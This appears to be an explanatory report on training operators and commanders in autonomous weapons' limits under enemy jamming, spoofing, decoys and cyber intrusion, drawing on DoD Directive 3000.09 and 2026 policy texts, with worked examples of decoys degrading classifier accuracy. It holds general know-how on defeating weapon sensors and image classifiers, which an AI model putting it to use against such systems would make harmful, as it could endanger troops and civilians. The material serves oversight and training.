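# Training operators and commanders in the limits of weapon autonomy under enemy interference

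## Weapon autonomy, enemy interference and the duty to train

Some weapons can find, follow or attack targets without a person steering them at every step. Armed forces that field such weapons have to train both operators, who run the weapon or the platform that carries it, and commanders, who authorise or direct its use and set its limits. Both groups need to learn what the weapon does by itself, where it fails, and how an enemy can make it fail. The enemy makes this different from ordinary equipment training. A weapon that works well on a test range may work badly against an opponent who has studied it, and the people in charge of it may get no warning of the change.

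The United States has put the duty to train in writing in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive sets the policy under which the American armed forces develop and use these weapons, and its definitions are now used in the wider public debate. Its wording may change, because in June President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. That deadline passed in early September 2026, but the latest publicly known version is still the one from January 2023.

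### Three degrees of autonomy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is an old example. It detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, classes it as "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

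A semi-autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, should engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, fit this definition because a human operator did most of the flying and chose the target, though the drone could keep chasing that target if the data link dropped out. The Department accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank in general.

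An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement. A standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at a missile faster than a sailor could, but the crew can still halt it.

A weapon's class depends on more than its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", the academic term for supervision. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. Trainees have to learn the mode and the rules in force as well as the machine.

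A weapon's classification as semi-autonomous can depend partly on how its crew is trained. The Department of Defense counts certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous although they lock on to a target only after launch. It does so because crews follow tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the written methods by which a unit employs a weapon. These make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. A crew that follows them badly may launch a missile that will attack whatever is in the seeker's view.

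The definition of a weapon system also affects who must be trained. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the weapon now includes the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems, so if the Department does not count this software as one, a staff officer who works with it all day could fall outside the duty to train.

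### What operators and commanders each need to know

An operator mostly needs to know what is happening now, including which mode the weapon is in, what it is tracking, how good the sensor data is, and what the weapon will do next if nobody intervenes. Above all, the operator needs to know when to stop it. The Department of Defense wants the controls to show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display can only show what the system has sensed, and an operator who does not know this may assume that the sky is clear when the screen is empty.

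Commanders make earlier and broader decisions than operators, including whether to use the weapon at all given what the enemy is likely to try, and where, for how long and against what it may operate. The Department's glossary defines "operator" but not "commander", but the policy applies to everyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of these weapons. Under the policy, an engagement should also stay within a time and an area that match what commanders and operators intended. If the weapon cannot keep within those limits, it should break off or return to an operator for more input. Commanders have to know how far they can trust it to do so when an enemy is interfering.

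A scenario in Just Security shows why the operator's kind of knowledge is not enough. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive is unclear on whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander needs to know what the drones would do at that point before approving the attack, because an operator who has lost the link cannot correct them afterwards. In a small unit, one person may do both jobs and then needs both kinds of knowledge.

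### Four ways to interfere

The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber-attacks as causes of failure but does not explain them. They affect a weapon and the people who use it in quite different ways.

Jamming drowns out a signal so that a receiver, radar or data link works worse or stops working. A radar picture fills with clutter, a satellite-navigation receiver loses its position, or a drone stops responding to its pilot. Users often notice, though a partial loss can pass for bad weather or a worn part. An autonomous weapon, however, may carry on despite the jamming. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could go on adjusting their flight paths after losing the radio signal. Designers add such functions so that jamming will not defeat the weapon. As a result,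 the weapon can continue an engagement after jamming has cut off its supervisor.

Spoofing feeds a system a false signal that it accepts as true. In satellite navigation, the usual example, the receiver calculates a wrong position and displays it exactly as it would display a right one. A weapon can then carry out its instructions correctly in the wrong place. A boundary drawn by a commander protects the people outside it only if the weapon's own position is right. Spoofing is therefore a likely source of failures that the system does not report and its user does not notice.

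A decoy is an object or emission made to be mistaken for a real target, such as an inflatable tank or a transmitter that imitates a radar. When a decoy fools a weapon, the weapon's sensors and software are still working to specification. Often the mistake only wastes a missile, but it is worse when the decoy is near people the commander meant to spare.

Cyber intrusion is unauthorised access to a weapon's software, data or network. The intruder may disable a function, corrupt the data on which the weapon relies or alter its behaviour. The directive's list includes infiltration of the industrial supply chain, so the harm may begin in a factory, before the weapon reaches the unit. Training can probably do least against this kind of interference. A crew can learn what normal behaviour looks like, when to stop using a weapon that departs from it, and whom to tell, but nobody can expect an operator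 to find altered code during a battle.

An enemy may do any of this to protect its own forces, but it may also have a political motive. In a June 2026 letter to the Secretary of Defense, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a friendly-fire incident or civilian deaths could cost American forces their access to bases and airspace in allied countries. That gives adversaries a motive to cause such incidents deliberately, by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon has fielded in haste. Gallego cited no case in which this had happened, and asked whether the Department had assessed the danger. The possibility still changes what a crew should prepare for, because such an enemy would want the weapon to fire at friendly forces or civilians.

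### The duty, and what counts as failure

Paragraph 2.9.b(8) of the directive sets out the duty to train against interference. The heads of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies must establish training, TTPs and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". This understanding must cover realistic operational conditions, "including as a result of possible adversary actions".

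The paragraph covers commanders as well as operators, whereas the neighbouring one, on certification, covers only operators. It requires both groups to understand the weapon's limits, so attending a course without absorbing it would not be enough. Because it links those limits to enemy interference, a lesson on how the weapon behaves in peacetime would cover only part of the subject. The Department of Defense attached no test or pass mark to the paragraph, so a service that wants to check its people's understanding has to work out its own method.

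The glossary's definition of "failure" shows why training and enemy action belong together. A failure is an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The listed causes include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures and unforeseen situations. The definition therefore covers both an operator who misreads a display and an enemy who feeds that display a false signal. When the Department issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists quoted a list that already included both human error and enemy cyber-attacks.

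This makes sense because the causes compound one another. Jamming can degrade the operator's picture, the operator then misjudges what remains, and the weapon fires. An investigator could correctly attribute the result to enemy interference, human error or a design fault. The word "perceived" means that a working weapon also counts as a failure if its crew wrongly believes it is broken, presumably because they may switch it off when it is needed.

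The Department most wants to prevent unintended engagements, in which force is used against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The directive's definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It treats minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to zero. Units must still achieve their missions, so training has to guard against wrongly holding fire as well as wrongly firing.

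### Relying too much and too little

Psychologists call the habits behind those errors automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its performance warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's output when it should be followed, often after seeing the system make a mistake. Calibrated reliance, which lies between the two, means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

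Enemy interference makes it harder for operators to know when to trust an autonomous system, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system labels 100 radar contacts as friendly or hostile and gets 95 right. An operator who accepts every label makes five errors. One who rejects 20 labels at random will, on average, discard 19 correct labels to catch one wrong one. Accepting every label therefore looks like the better habit, and months of practice without interference will reinforce it. If an enemy then interferes and the system gets only 60 labels right, but the screen looks the same, the operator who accepts everything makes 40 errors. Rejecting labels indiscriminately is still a poor remedy, since most remain correct. It would help if operators could tell that conditions have changed and which labels to doubt, but how far training can teach this is an open question.

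Training becomes more urgent as machines initiate more actions. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, the new text envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the envisaged change comes, more people will monitor actions started by machines instead of starting them themselves.

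### Where evidence might come from

No single kind of evidence shows whether training gives people an understanding that holds when an enemy interferes. Most existing evidence either concerns automation with no enemy present or involves an enemy but doesn't measure anyone's training, so each kind can help answer only a narrower question.

- Official documents: what do armed forces undertake to teach, and to whom? A directive is good evidence of an obligation and no evidence that anyone learned anything.
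- Theory: which effects of interference could a well-trained person notice at all, and which would stay hidden from anybody?
- Accident inquiries: what had the crew learned about the weapon, and did gaps in that knowledge contribute to the deaths? Investigators can reconstruct one event in great detail, usually one in which no enemy had tampered with the system.
- Experiments: do people who receive training rely on a system more accurately than people who do not? Only here can researchers isolate the effect of training with some confidence, though mostly on simulated tasks far from combat.
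- Exercises against an opposing force, meaning troops who play the enemy and are free to react: does a crew's understanding survive someone who is trying to defeat it?
- Wartime use: what do crews learn, and what do they change, once jamming and deception are part of daily life? The enemy is real, but secrecy and propaganda distort the accounts, and there is seldom an untrained unit to compare with.
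- Reviews of training and operational tests, which are trials of a weapon by typical users in conditions close to combat: do the armed forces check whether their people understand, and would the check reveal it if they did not?

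## What official documents require people to be taught

The US military has been required to teach people how an enemy can defeat an autonomous weapon since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version repeats the paragraph on this training almost word for word. The services have therefore had 14 years to work out what such a course should contain.

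The text around that paragraph changed more. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Neither assessment addressed training, where a few small edits matter.

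### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In 2012 the Department of Defense promised that testing, training, doctrine and TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures) would together "ensure" that a weapon works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, finishes its engagements in the time that commanders and operators intended, and seldom fails in dangerous ways. In 2023 the Department weakened this promise to require only that the same measures "provide sufficient confidence" of these results, and the directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient.

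A critic could fairly call the new wording a loophole, but it is also more accurate. Nobody can guarantee that a weapon will work against an adaptive enemy, and a crew that believes in a guarantee has less reason to watch for trouble. The people who use the weapon in battle face whatever doubt remains after testing, so a good course would tell them how far the testers trust the weapon, under what conditions they tested it, and which enemy measures they never tried. But the directive does not require anyone to give test results to the people who write the courses.

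The training paragraph still uses the word "ensure." Read literally, it requires the services to be certain that people understand the weapon, while they need only be confident in the weapon itself. This difference is probably accidental, since the revision barely changed that paragraph.

Two additions in the 2023 text affect what a course should contain. The first explicitly mentions countermeasures but describes adversaries as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so instructors don't have to cover every conceivable one. Someone still has to decide what a given enemy can do, and the answer will go out of date. The second says weapons should stay within an intended area and other operational constraints, whereas the 2012 text mentioned only time. Commanders therefore have to set more limits and learn how each one can fail.

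The 2023 version dropped a rule about lost communications, and this deletion may matter more than either addition. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if the link degraded or failed, the weapon would not choose and attack targets that an authorised operator had not selected. The old rule still has some effect, because the 2023 definition confines a semi-autonomous weapon to targets that an operator has selected, and a weapon with an autonomous mode may need approval from senior officials. But instructors can no longer point to one plain sentence about what happens when an enemy jams the link, so they have to find out what each weapon does and teach that.

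The 2023 version also introduced a duty to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing, which could include a new enemy jammer. It does not require the services to retrain crews at the same time. Crews have to wait for the periodic review of training, for which the directive sets no interval.

The directive does not cover everyone an enemy could deceive. Both versions exclude unarmed drones, for example, so the training requirement does not apply to the crew of an unarmed surveillance drone that finds targets for someone else's missile. An enemy decoy can mislead that crew as easily as it can mislead the missile. Other rules may still require the crew to be trained.

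### Who holds which duty

The directive divides the work of training among several officials, and none of them has charge of all of it.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness sets policy for training on these weapons and oversees that training, including courses for individuals and the collective training of units and staffs. Training staffs matters because a headquarters that plans attacks can misunderstand a weapon as badly as the crew that launches it. The under secretary works through the Department's general directive on military training and does not run the courses.

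The services, US Special Operations Command and the defence agencies do most of the practical work. They must develop training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures for each weapon, certify that operators have been trained, and meet the wider duty in paragraph 2.9.b(8). In practice, the service that buys a weapon decides what users should know about its faults. That service knows the weapon best, but it may be reluctant to teach a long list of weaknesses in something it has just bought.

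The 2023 text adds joint training and joint tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning those that several services share, to the duties of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under the 2012 text, the chairman was to publish joint doctrine "as appropriate" and advise on needs and employment, but had no duty to train anyone. The addition fills a gap, because services that each train their own people well can still fail when they operate together. For example, the Army might teach its crews to hold fire when identification signals become unreliable, while the Air Force assumes that they will keep firing.

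Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, must use the weapons in a way that fits their design, testing, certification, operator training, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Training therefore limits how the weapons may be used. If a crew has only practised with satellite navigation working, sending it into an area where the enemy jams that navigation would be hard to reconcile with the directive, even if the weapon could still work. However, the clause refers only to operator training. It does not require combatant commanders to train themselves or their staffs in the weapon's limits, so they depend on what the services have taught them.

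The directive also contains a more general requirement, taken from the Department's AI ethical principles of February 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it, and how people are meant to operate it. For example, an operator who knows that a target-recognition program learned mainly from pictures of desert vehicles has a reason to doubt it in a snowy forest. But the words "relevant" and "appropriate" leave the services almost complete freedom to decide who learns this and how much.

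The directive mentions curricula only for the people who test these weapons, and it assigns those curricula to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. It gives the people who fire the weapons only a general duty.

### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive so that policy would keep up with AI, lead to the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and match the administration's wider aims. It did not specify what the new version should require operators or commanders to learn.

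The 2012 version of the directive already required the Department to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, so CSIS slightly overstates the change when it describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly review is new, though. It gives the Department a regular chance to add what crews have learned about an enemy, but it could also leave instructors teaching rules that change before a course has run its full cycle. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy may be outdated six months after it is written. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the opposite worry from Senator Gallego, who thought the timetable for the rewrite was too "compressed".

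By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no public report of a new version had appeared. One may exist anyway, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex. Congress should hear of any change, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but that notice need not be public. The House defence bill would separately require the Pentagon to update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

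The Pentagon has also been changing the organisations that will do the training. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November about a new four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned weapons. The memo set 4 December as the date for telling the services how to organise career fields for robotics, and 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work. Career fields determine whether operating such a weapon is a profession or an extra task for a soldier with another job. The command is also meant to have "service-like authorities", which would give it a standing similar to that of Special Operations Command, which is named in the directive's training paragraph. If the new command starts to develop weapons and train people as a service does, the Department will probably have to name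 it there too, or leave its share of the duty unclear.

NSPM-11 contains one training order of its own, which gave the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". Relevant personnel should learn to use AI in line with the applicable guidance and stay literate in the latest AI, including its "capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". Directive 3000.09 also uses the words "capabilities" and "limitations", but it applies them to a particular weapon rather than to AI in general. Someone could therefore complete a general AI course without learning what a particular missile does when it loses its link.

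The curriculum clause does not mention enemies, but other parts of the memorandum do. One of its goals is to deny adversaries the ability to disable or degrade AI systems on which American forces depend, and its definition of "robustness" includes performance outside intended conditions. The means it lists for this are contracts, security measures, testing and research. These are sensible, and a weapon that resists interference is better than a crew that has to notice it, but the crew must still deal with any interference the engineers failed to prevent.

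It is also unclear who would teach all this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education on the Department's AI guidelines, had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO thought it unlikely that the Pentagon would fill the rest.

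The same report gives a rough idea of how far practice lags behind official documents. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project, with the projects covering tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the product in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not match the Department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the product continuously once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that memo from a binding instruction. The services may follow a directive more closely, since it carries more weight than a memo.

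### Doctrine on relying too much on AI

Joint targeting doctrine, which tells American forces how to decide what to attack, comes closer to addressing when to trust a machine. The April 2026 revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so the public knows its contents only through a Bloomberg News account published by NDTV. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

According to Bloomberg, the doctrine tells the armed forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking or "proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

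This warns commanders as well as operators against automation bias, though it doesn't use the term. But reading that over-reliance is dangerous does not teach a commander how much reliance is too much, or what the first sign of a deceived sensor looks like. Bloomberg's account does not mention a training requirement, jamming, deception, or a warning against the opposite mistake of ignoring a system that is right.

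The rest of the doctrine is in tension with this caution. It says AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A faster cycle leaves less time for oversight. The doctrine also says AI will compare data from several platforms to check whether information is true. This should catch some false signals, but it will help less if an enemy deceives several sensors at once or the platforms all draw on the same faulty source.

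Pentagon officials have been unclear about who must exercise the caution. One told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not contain the phrase "in the loop". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. A person may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate by itself.

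The difference determines whose training matters most. An operator who really approves every attack is the last person who can notice that something is wrong, but if the human judgement comes before launch, the commander has to foresee the interference. A training plan based on the official's description alone would mostly train the wrong person.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He told the Department not to count buying, testing or delivering such a system as a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right people, permissions and training in place. The memo also calls for legal reviews within ten days and lets officials grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. An interim approval can put a weapon into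 the field before anyone has tried it against much interference, so early crews would need to be told plainly what remains untested. ExecutiveGov describes no requirement to tell them.

The American texts compare as follows on whether they mention enemy interference, whether they cover commanders, what people have to learn, and how much training is enough.

| Text | Enemy interference | Commanders | What people have to learn | Hours or pass mark |
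|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 versions | Yes: the training paragraph covers adversary actions, and the 2023 glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys | Yes | How the system's autonomy functions, what it can do and where its limits lie | None |
| NSPM-11, curriculum clause | No | Only as "relevant personnel" | How to use AI under existing guidance; what current AI can and cannot do | None |
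| Joint targeting doctrine, 2026, as reported by NDTV | None reported | Yes, as the people responsible for attacks | No training requirement reported, only a caution about over-reliance | None reported |
| Counter-drone memo, 2026, as reported by ExecutiveGov | None reported | Told to weigh the risk of delay; no training duty reported | Enough for operators to use the system lawfully and safely | None reported |

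The 14-year-old paragraph is still the strongest of these because it is the only one that clearly connects training with enemy action and includes commanders. It may be reasonable for a directive to leave out hours and pass marks, since operators of a missile-defence battery and of a small attack drone need very different courses. A lower-level document then has to set them, but the directive does not require the services to publish it.

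### British and NATO standards

Other governments have also set out the role people should play in the use of military AI. The Cove, an Australian Army professional website, summarises several of these standards. The November 2024 version of Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Ministry of Defence's broader policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for AI in defence, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility.

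All of these phrases describe a role without specifying what a person must know to fill it, so they imply a need for training only indirectly. People cannot oversee a weapon appropriately if they do not know when its information about its surroundings has become unreliable. Nor can anyone judge which kind of involvement suits the context without considering the enemy, who is a large part of it. A government could therefore read any of these standards as requiring training on jamming and deception. It could also read them as satisfied by a trained operator with a working stop button, without considering what happens if the link between the button and the weapon fails.

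### Limits or training

Some governments and campaigners think no amount of training is enough for certain weapons, and want legal limits on them. According to The Cove, 42 states made a joint statement in September 2025 to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, supporting meaningful human control. Australia did not join them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on such weapons, describing them as "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant".

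Training commanders better does not address the objection that it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill, and is not intended to.

The objection from unpredictability is different, and training is relevant to it. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A commander can only weigh what someone can predict. Training can pass on what engineers, testers or other crews have learned about a weapon, but if none of them knows how it will behave when an enemy deceives its sensors, more training will not help. Protecting civilians then requires a government to forbid the weapon, or to confine it to targets, places and times where even its worst behaviour would do them little harm.

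The American AI company Anthropic made a related argument in its dispute with the Pentagon, which uses its software. It insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Unlike Guterres's moral objection, an objection about reliability can weaken as the technology improves.

The United States prefers to rely on human judgement, testing and training. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Supporters want these weapons partly because they expect them to keep working where an enemy has degraded or cut communications and a remotely operated weapon would be useless. A rule that always required a live link to a human would give an advantage to the side with better jammers.

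There are other arguments for this position. No weapon is perfectly predictable, and an enemy's new countermeasure can disrupt one that seemed well understood, so a ban on "unpredictable" weapons would need a threshold. Testing can show how often a weapon fails under known kinds of interference, and commanders can learn the results in training. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. But he also favoured a law, alongside policy, to make human judgement central to decisions about force.

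That trust is the weak point. A legal threshold would bind a commander who is under pressure to use a weapon, which a course can't do because it only informs. The argument from testing covers only the interference that testers thought of, and an adaptive enemy will look for the kind they missed.

The two approaches overlap, since Directive 3000.09 already relies on limits of time and area. Those limits work only if commanders set them well, which takes training, and if the weapon can detect that it has crossed them, which an enemy may prevent. Apart from moral objections, the dispute therefore depends heavily on how much anyone can know, before and during an attack, about how interference affects a weapon.

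## Theory: how interference changes a weapon's behaviour and what its users can know

A commander who limits a weapon to one area, a set time and one type of target depends on the weapon to measure its position and the time correctly and to identify the target. Interference disrupts this. Sometimes the weapon detects the problem and warns its crew, but it can also carry on without warning. Training can help much more with the problems that trigger a warning.

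One invented example is a small armed drone that searches a square area five kilometres on each side for up to 30 minutes and attacks the first mobile missile launcher it finds. The commander has chosen the area, the time limit and the type of target. The operator watches over a data link and can call off the attack, which makes the drone an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Real weapons differ in detail, but most must perform the same tasks.

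### One attack, step by step

The drone has to reach the box and stay inside it. It normally gets its position from satellites, and if the enemy jams their signals, the receiver will usually report that it has lost its fix. The drone then falls back on inertial navigation, which estimates its position by adding up its movements since the last good fix, so small errors accumulate. If the estimate drifts by 20 metres a minute, the drone could be 300 metres off after 15 minutes, and there may be a village 300 metres outside the box. The operator should know how fast the error grows and how large it can get before the mission should stop. The commander should have left at least that much margin when drawing the box.

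Spoofing is worse than jamming, because the drone may be over a village while the operator's map shows it inside its assigned area. Engineers can make the drone compare its satellite position with its inertial one, but this reveals spoofing only when the two differ by more than the expected error in the inertial estimate. Operators therefore need practice in checking the map against something else, such as whether the camera shows a river where the map does. Before the attack, commanders should ask whether the weapon has a second way to find its position, and choose another weapon or another place if it doesn't.

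The same error can make the procedures for semi-autonomous missiles that lock on after launch fail. If such a missile is a kilometre off course, the area its seeker searches, which the Department of Defense calls the "acquisition basket", contains different objects, even if the crew followed the procedures perfectly.

Once in the box, the drone has to detect objects, and radar jamming shortens the distance at which it can do so. A good display shows that the radar is degraded, but a poor one only shows fewer objects, which looks like empty countryside. Spoofing can add objects that do not exist. Sensors can also mislead without enemy interference. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about a UN study of such errors, gives the hypothetical example of a camera trained in the desert glare of a New Mexico test range that misreads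 a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. Nothing is broken in that case, so there is probably no warning. Operators have to learn to tell whether a sensor finds nothing because nothing is there or because it can't detect what is. Commanders should know how much of the box the drone can search under jamming, because an unsuccessful search may be weak evidence that the area is empty.

The classifier, the software that sorts objects into categories, then gives each object a score and treats it as a launcher if the score passes a threshold. The score reflects how closely the object resembles the examples the software learned from. It isn't necessarily the probability that the object is a launcher, though an operator who sees "94%" on a screen may well read it that way. A good decoy gets a high score because it looks like a launcher, and the display shows no fault because nothing has malfunctioned.

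Image recognition can also fail on objects that would not fool a person. Popular Science describes researchers who used tape to make the 3 on a 35 mph speed-limit sign look a little more like an 8, after which a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Other researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified the apple as an iPod. Neither case involved a weapon, both date from 2021 or earlier, and newer software may resist these tricks. But the general problem has persisted, and Lopez Pellicer (2025) was still proposing a way to score the defences of camera-based autonomous systems against such attacks.

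A crew could not have predicted either mistake by relying on its own eyesight. Operators should therefore see examples of what the software confuses with a launcher, including things no person would mistake for one. Commanders need an estimate of how many decoys the enemy has in the box, because that number can matter more than the quality of the software.

The data link carries the drone's picture to the operator and the operator's commands back. If jamming cuts the link completely, the picture freezes or disappears, which clearly warns the operator but leaves them unable to see what the drone does next. Partial jamming can be harder to handle. Suppose the drone starts its dive ten seconds before impact. If the picture arrives three seconds late and a command takes three seconds to travel back, the operator has four seconds to recognise a mistake and send the command to stop. Spoofing could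 leave the operator with a false picture or status message. Operators should practise with late and frozen pictures, and learn at what delay they can no longer intervene. Where jamming is likely, commanders should approve only attacks that they would accept even if nobody could stop them.

Before it attacks, the drone checks that it is inside the box, within the time limit and looking at a launcher. A false position can pass the check on the box and a decoy can pass the check on the target, so the drone can attack the wrong thing even when every check works as designed. The operator may not catch the error, because the position and the label on the screen both come from the drone. To add to the drone's checks, the operator needs information from another source, such as a scout's report that the launchers left this morning. The commander must know which reports are really independent and get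 them to the operator in time.

Designers also have to decide what the drone does when it loses something it needs. It might continue, circle and wait, fly home or destroy itself. Directive 3000.09 gives a weapon that cannot keep within its limits two options, breaking off or asking the operator. Once the enemy has cut the link, the weapon can only break off. A spoofed drone may not detect that it needs to do either.

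The International Committee of the Red Cross noted in a paper for the UN talks on these weapons, ICRC (2019), that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set stringent requirements for human intervention or a fail-safe. A factory robot can often just stop, but an armed drone in flight can't, and all its fallbacks have drawbacks. Flying home requires navigation, self-destruction drops debris on whatever is below, and breaking off whenever there is jamming lets the enemy stop attacks simply by jamming. Operators should know by heart what the weapon does after each kind of loss, and after two losses at once. If the fallback is a setting, commanders have to choose it before launch, based on the enemy's likely interference.

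### What decoys do to accuracy

Suppose the box contains 20 launchers and 80 other objects, such as lorries and farm machines. The classifier accepts 95% of the launchers and wrongly accepts 5% of the other objects. It raises 23 alerts, 19 for launchers and four for other objects, so 83% of its alerts are right. The enemy then adds 40 decoys, and the classifier accepts 60% of them.

| | Launchers accepted | Other objects accepted | Decoys accepted | Total alerts | Alerts that are right |
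|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without decoys | 19 of 20 | 4 of 80 | None present | 23 | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| With 40 decoys | 19 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 24 of 40 | 47 | 19 of 47 (40%) |

The software has not changed, and its makers' claim that it accepts 95% of launchers and only 5% of ordinary objects is still true. But if ten drones each attacked one alert at random, without the decoys they would hit about eight launchers, and with them about four. With *D* decoys, the share of correct alerts is 19 / (23 + 0.6*D*), so 25 decoys are enough to make half the alerts wrong.

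An accuracy figure learned in peacetime therefore doesn't carry over to war, even if the weapon works exactly as it did on the range. Accuracy depends on the surroundings as well as the software, and the surroundings can change without any deception. If only five of the original 100 objects were launchers, the classifier would on average raise as many false alerts as correct ones. An instructor who tells a class that the weapon is "83% accurate" should also say how many targets and decoys the testers used.

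The classifier still finds 19 of the 20 launchers, so a crew that checks only whether the drone finds launchers will not notice the change. The number of alerts doubles, which is a useful sign, but it would also rise if the enemy had brought in more launchers. The crew needs another source of information to tell which has happened.

Raising the threshold makes alerts only modestly more accurate and causes the drone to miss more launchers. Suppose the classifier then accepts 70% of launchers, 2.5% of ordinary objects and 30% of decoys. It raises 28 alerts, of which 14 are right, so the share of correct alerts rises from 40% to 50%. But the drone now misses six launchers instead of one, and those launchers can still fire. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what is near the decoys and what the launchers threaten, and the commander is better placed than the software to judge both.

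### Failures without a warning

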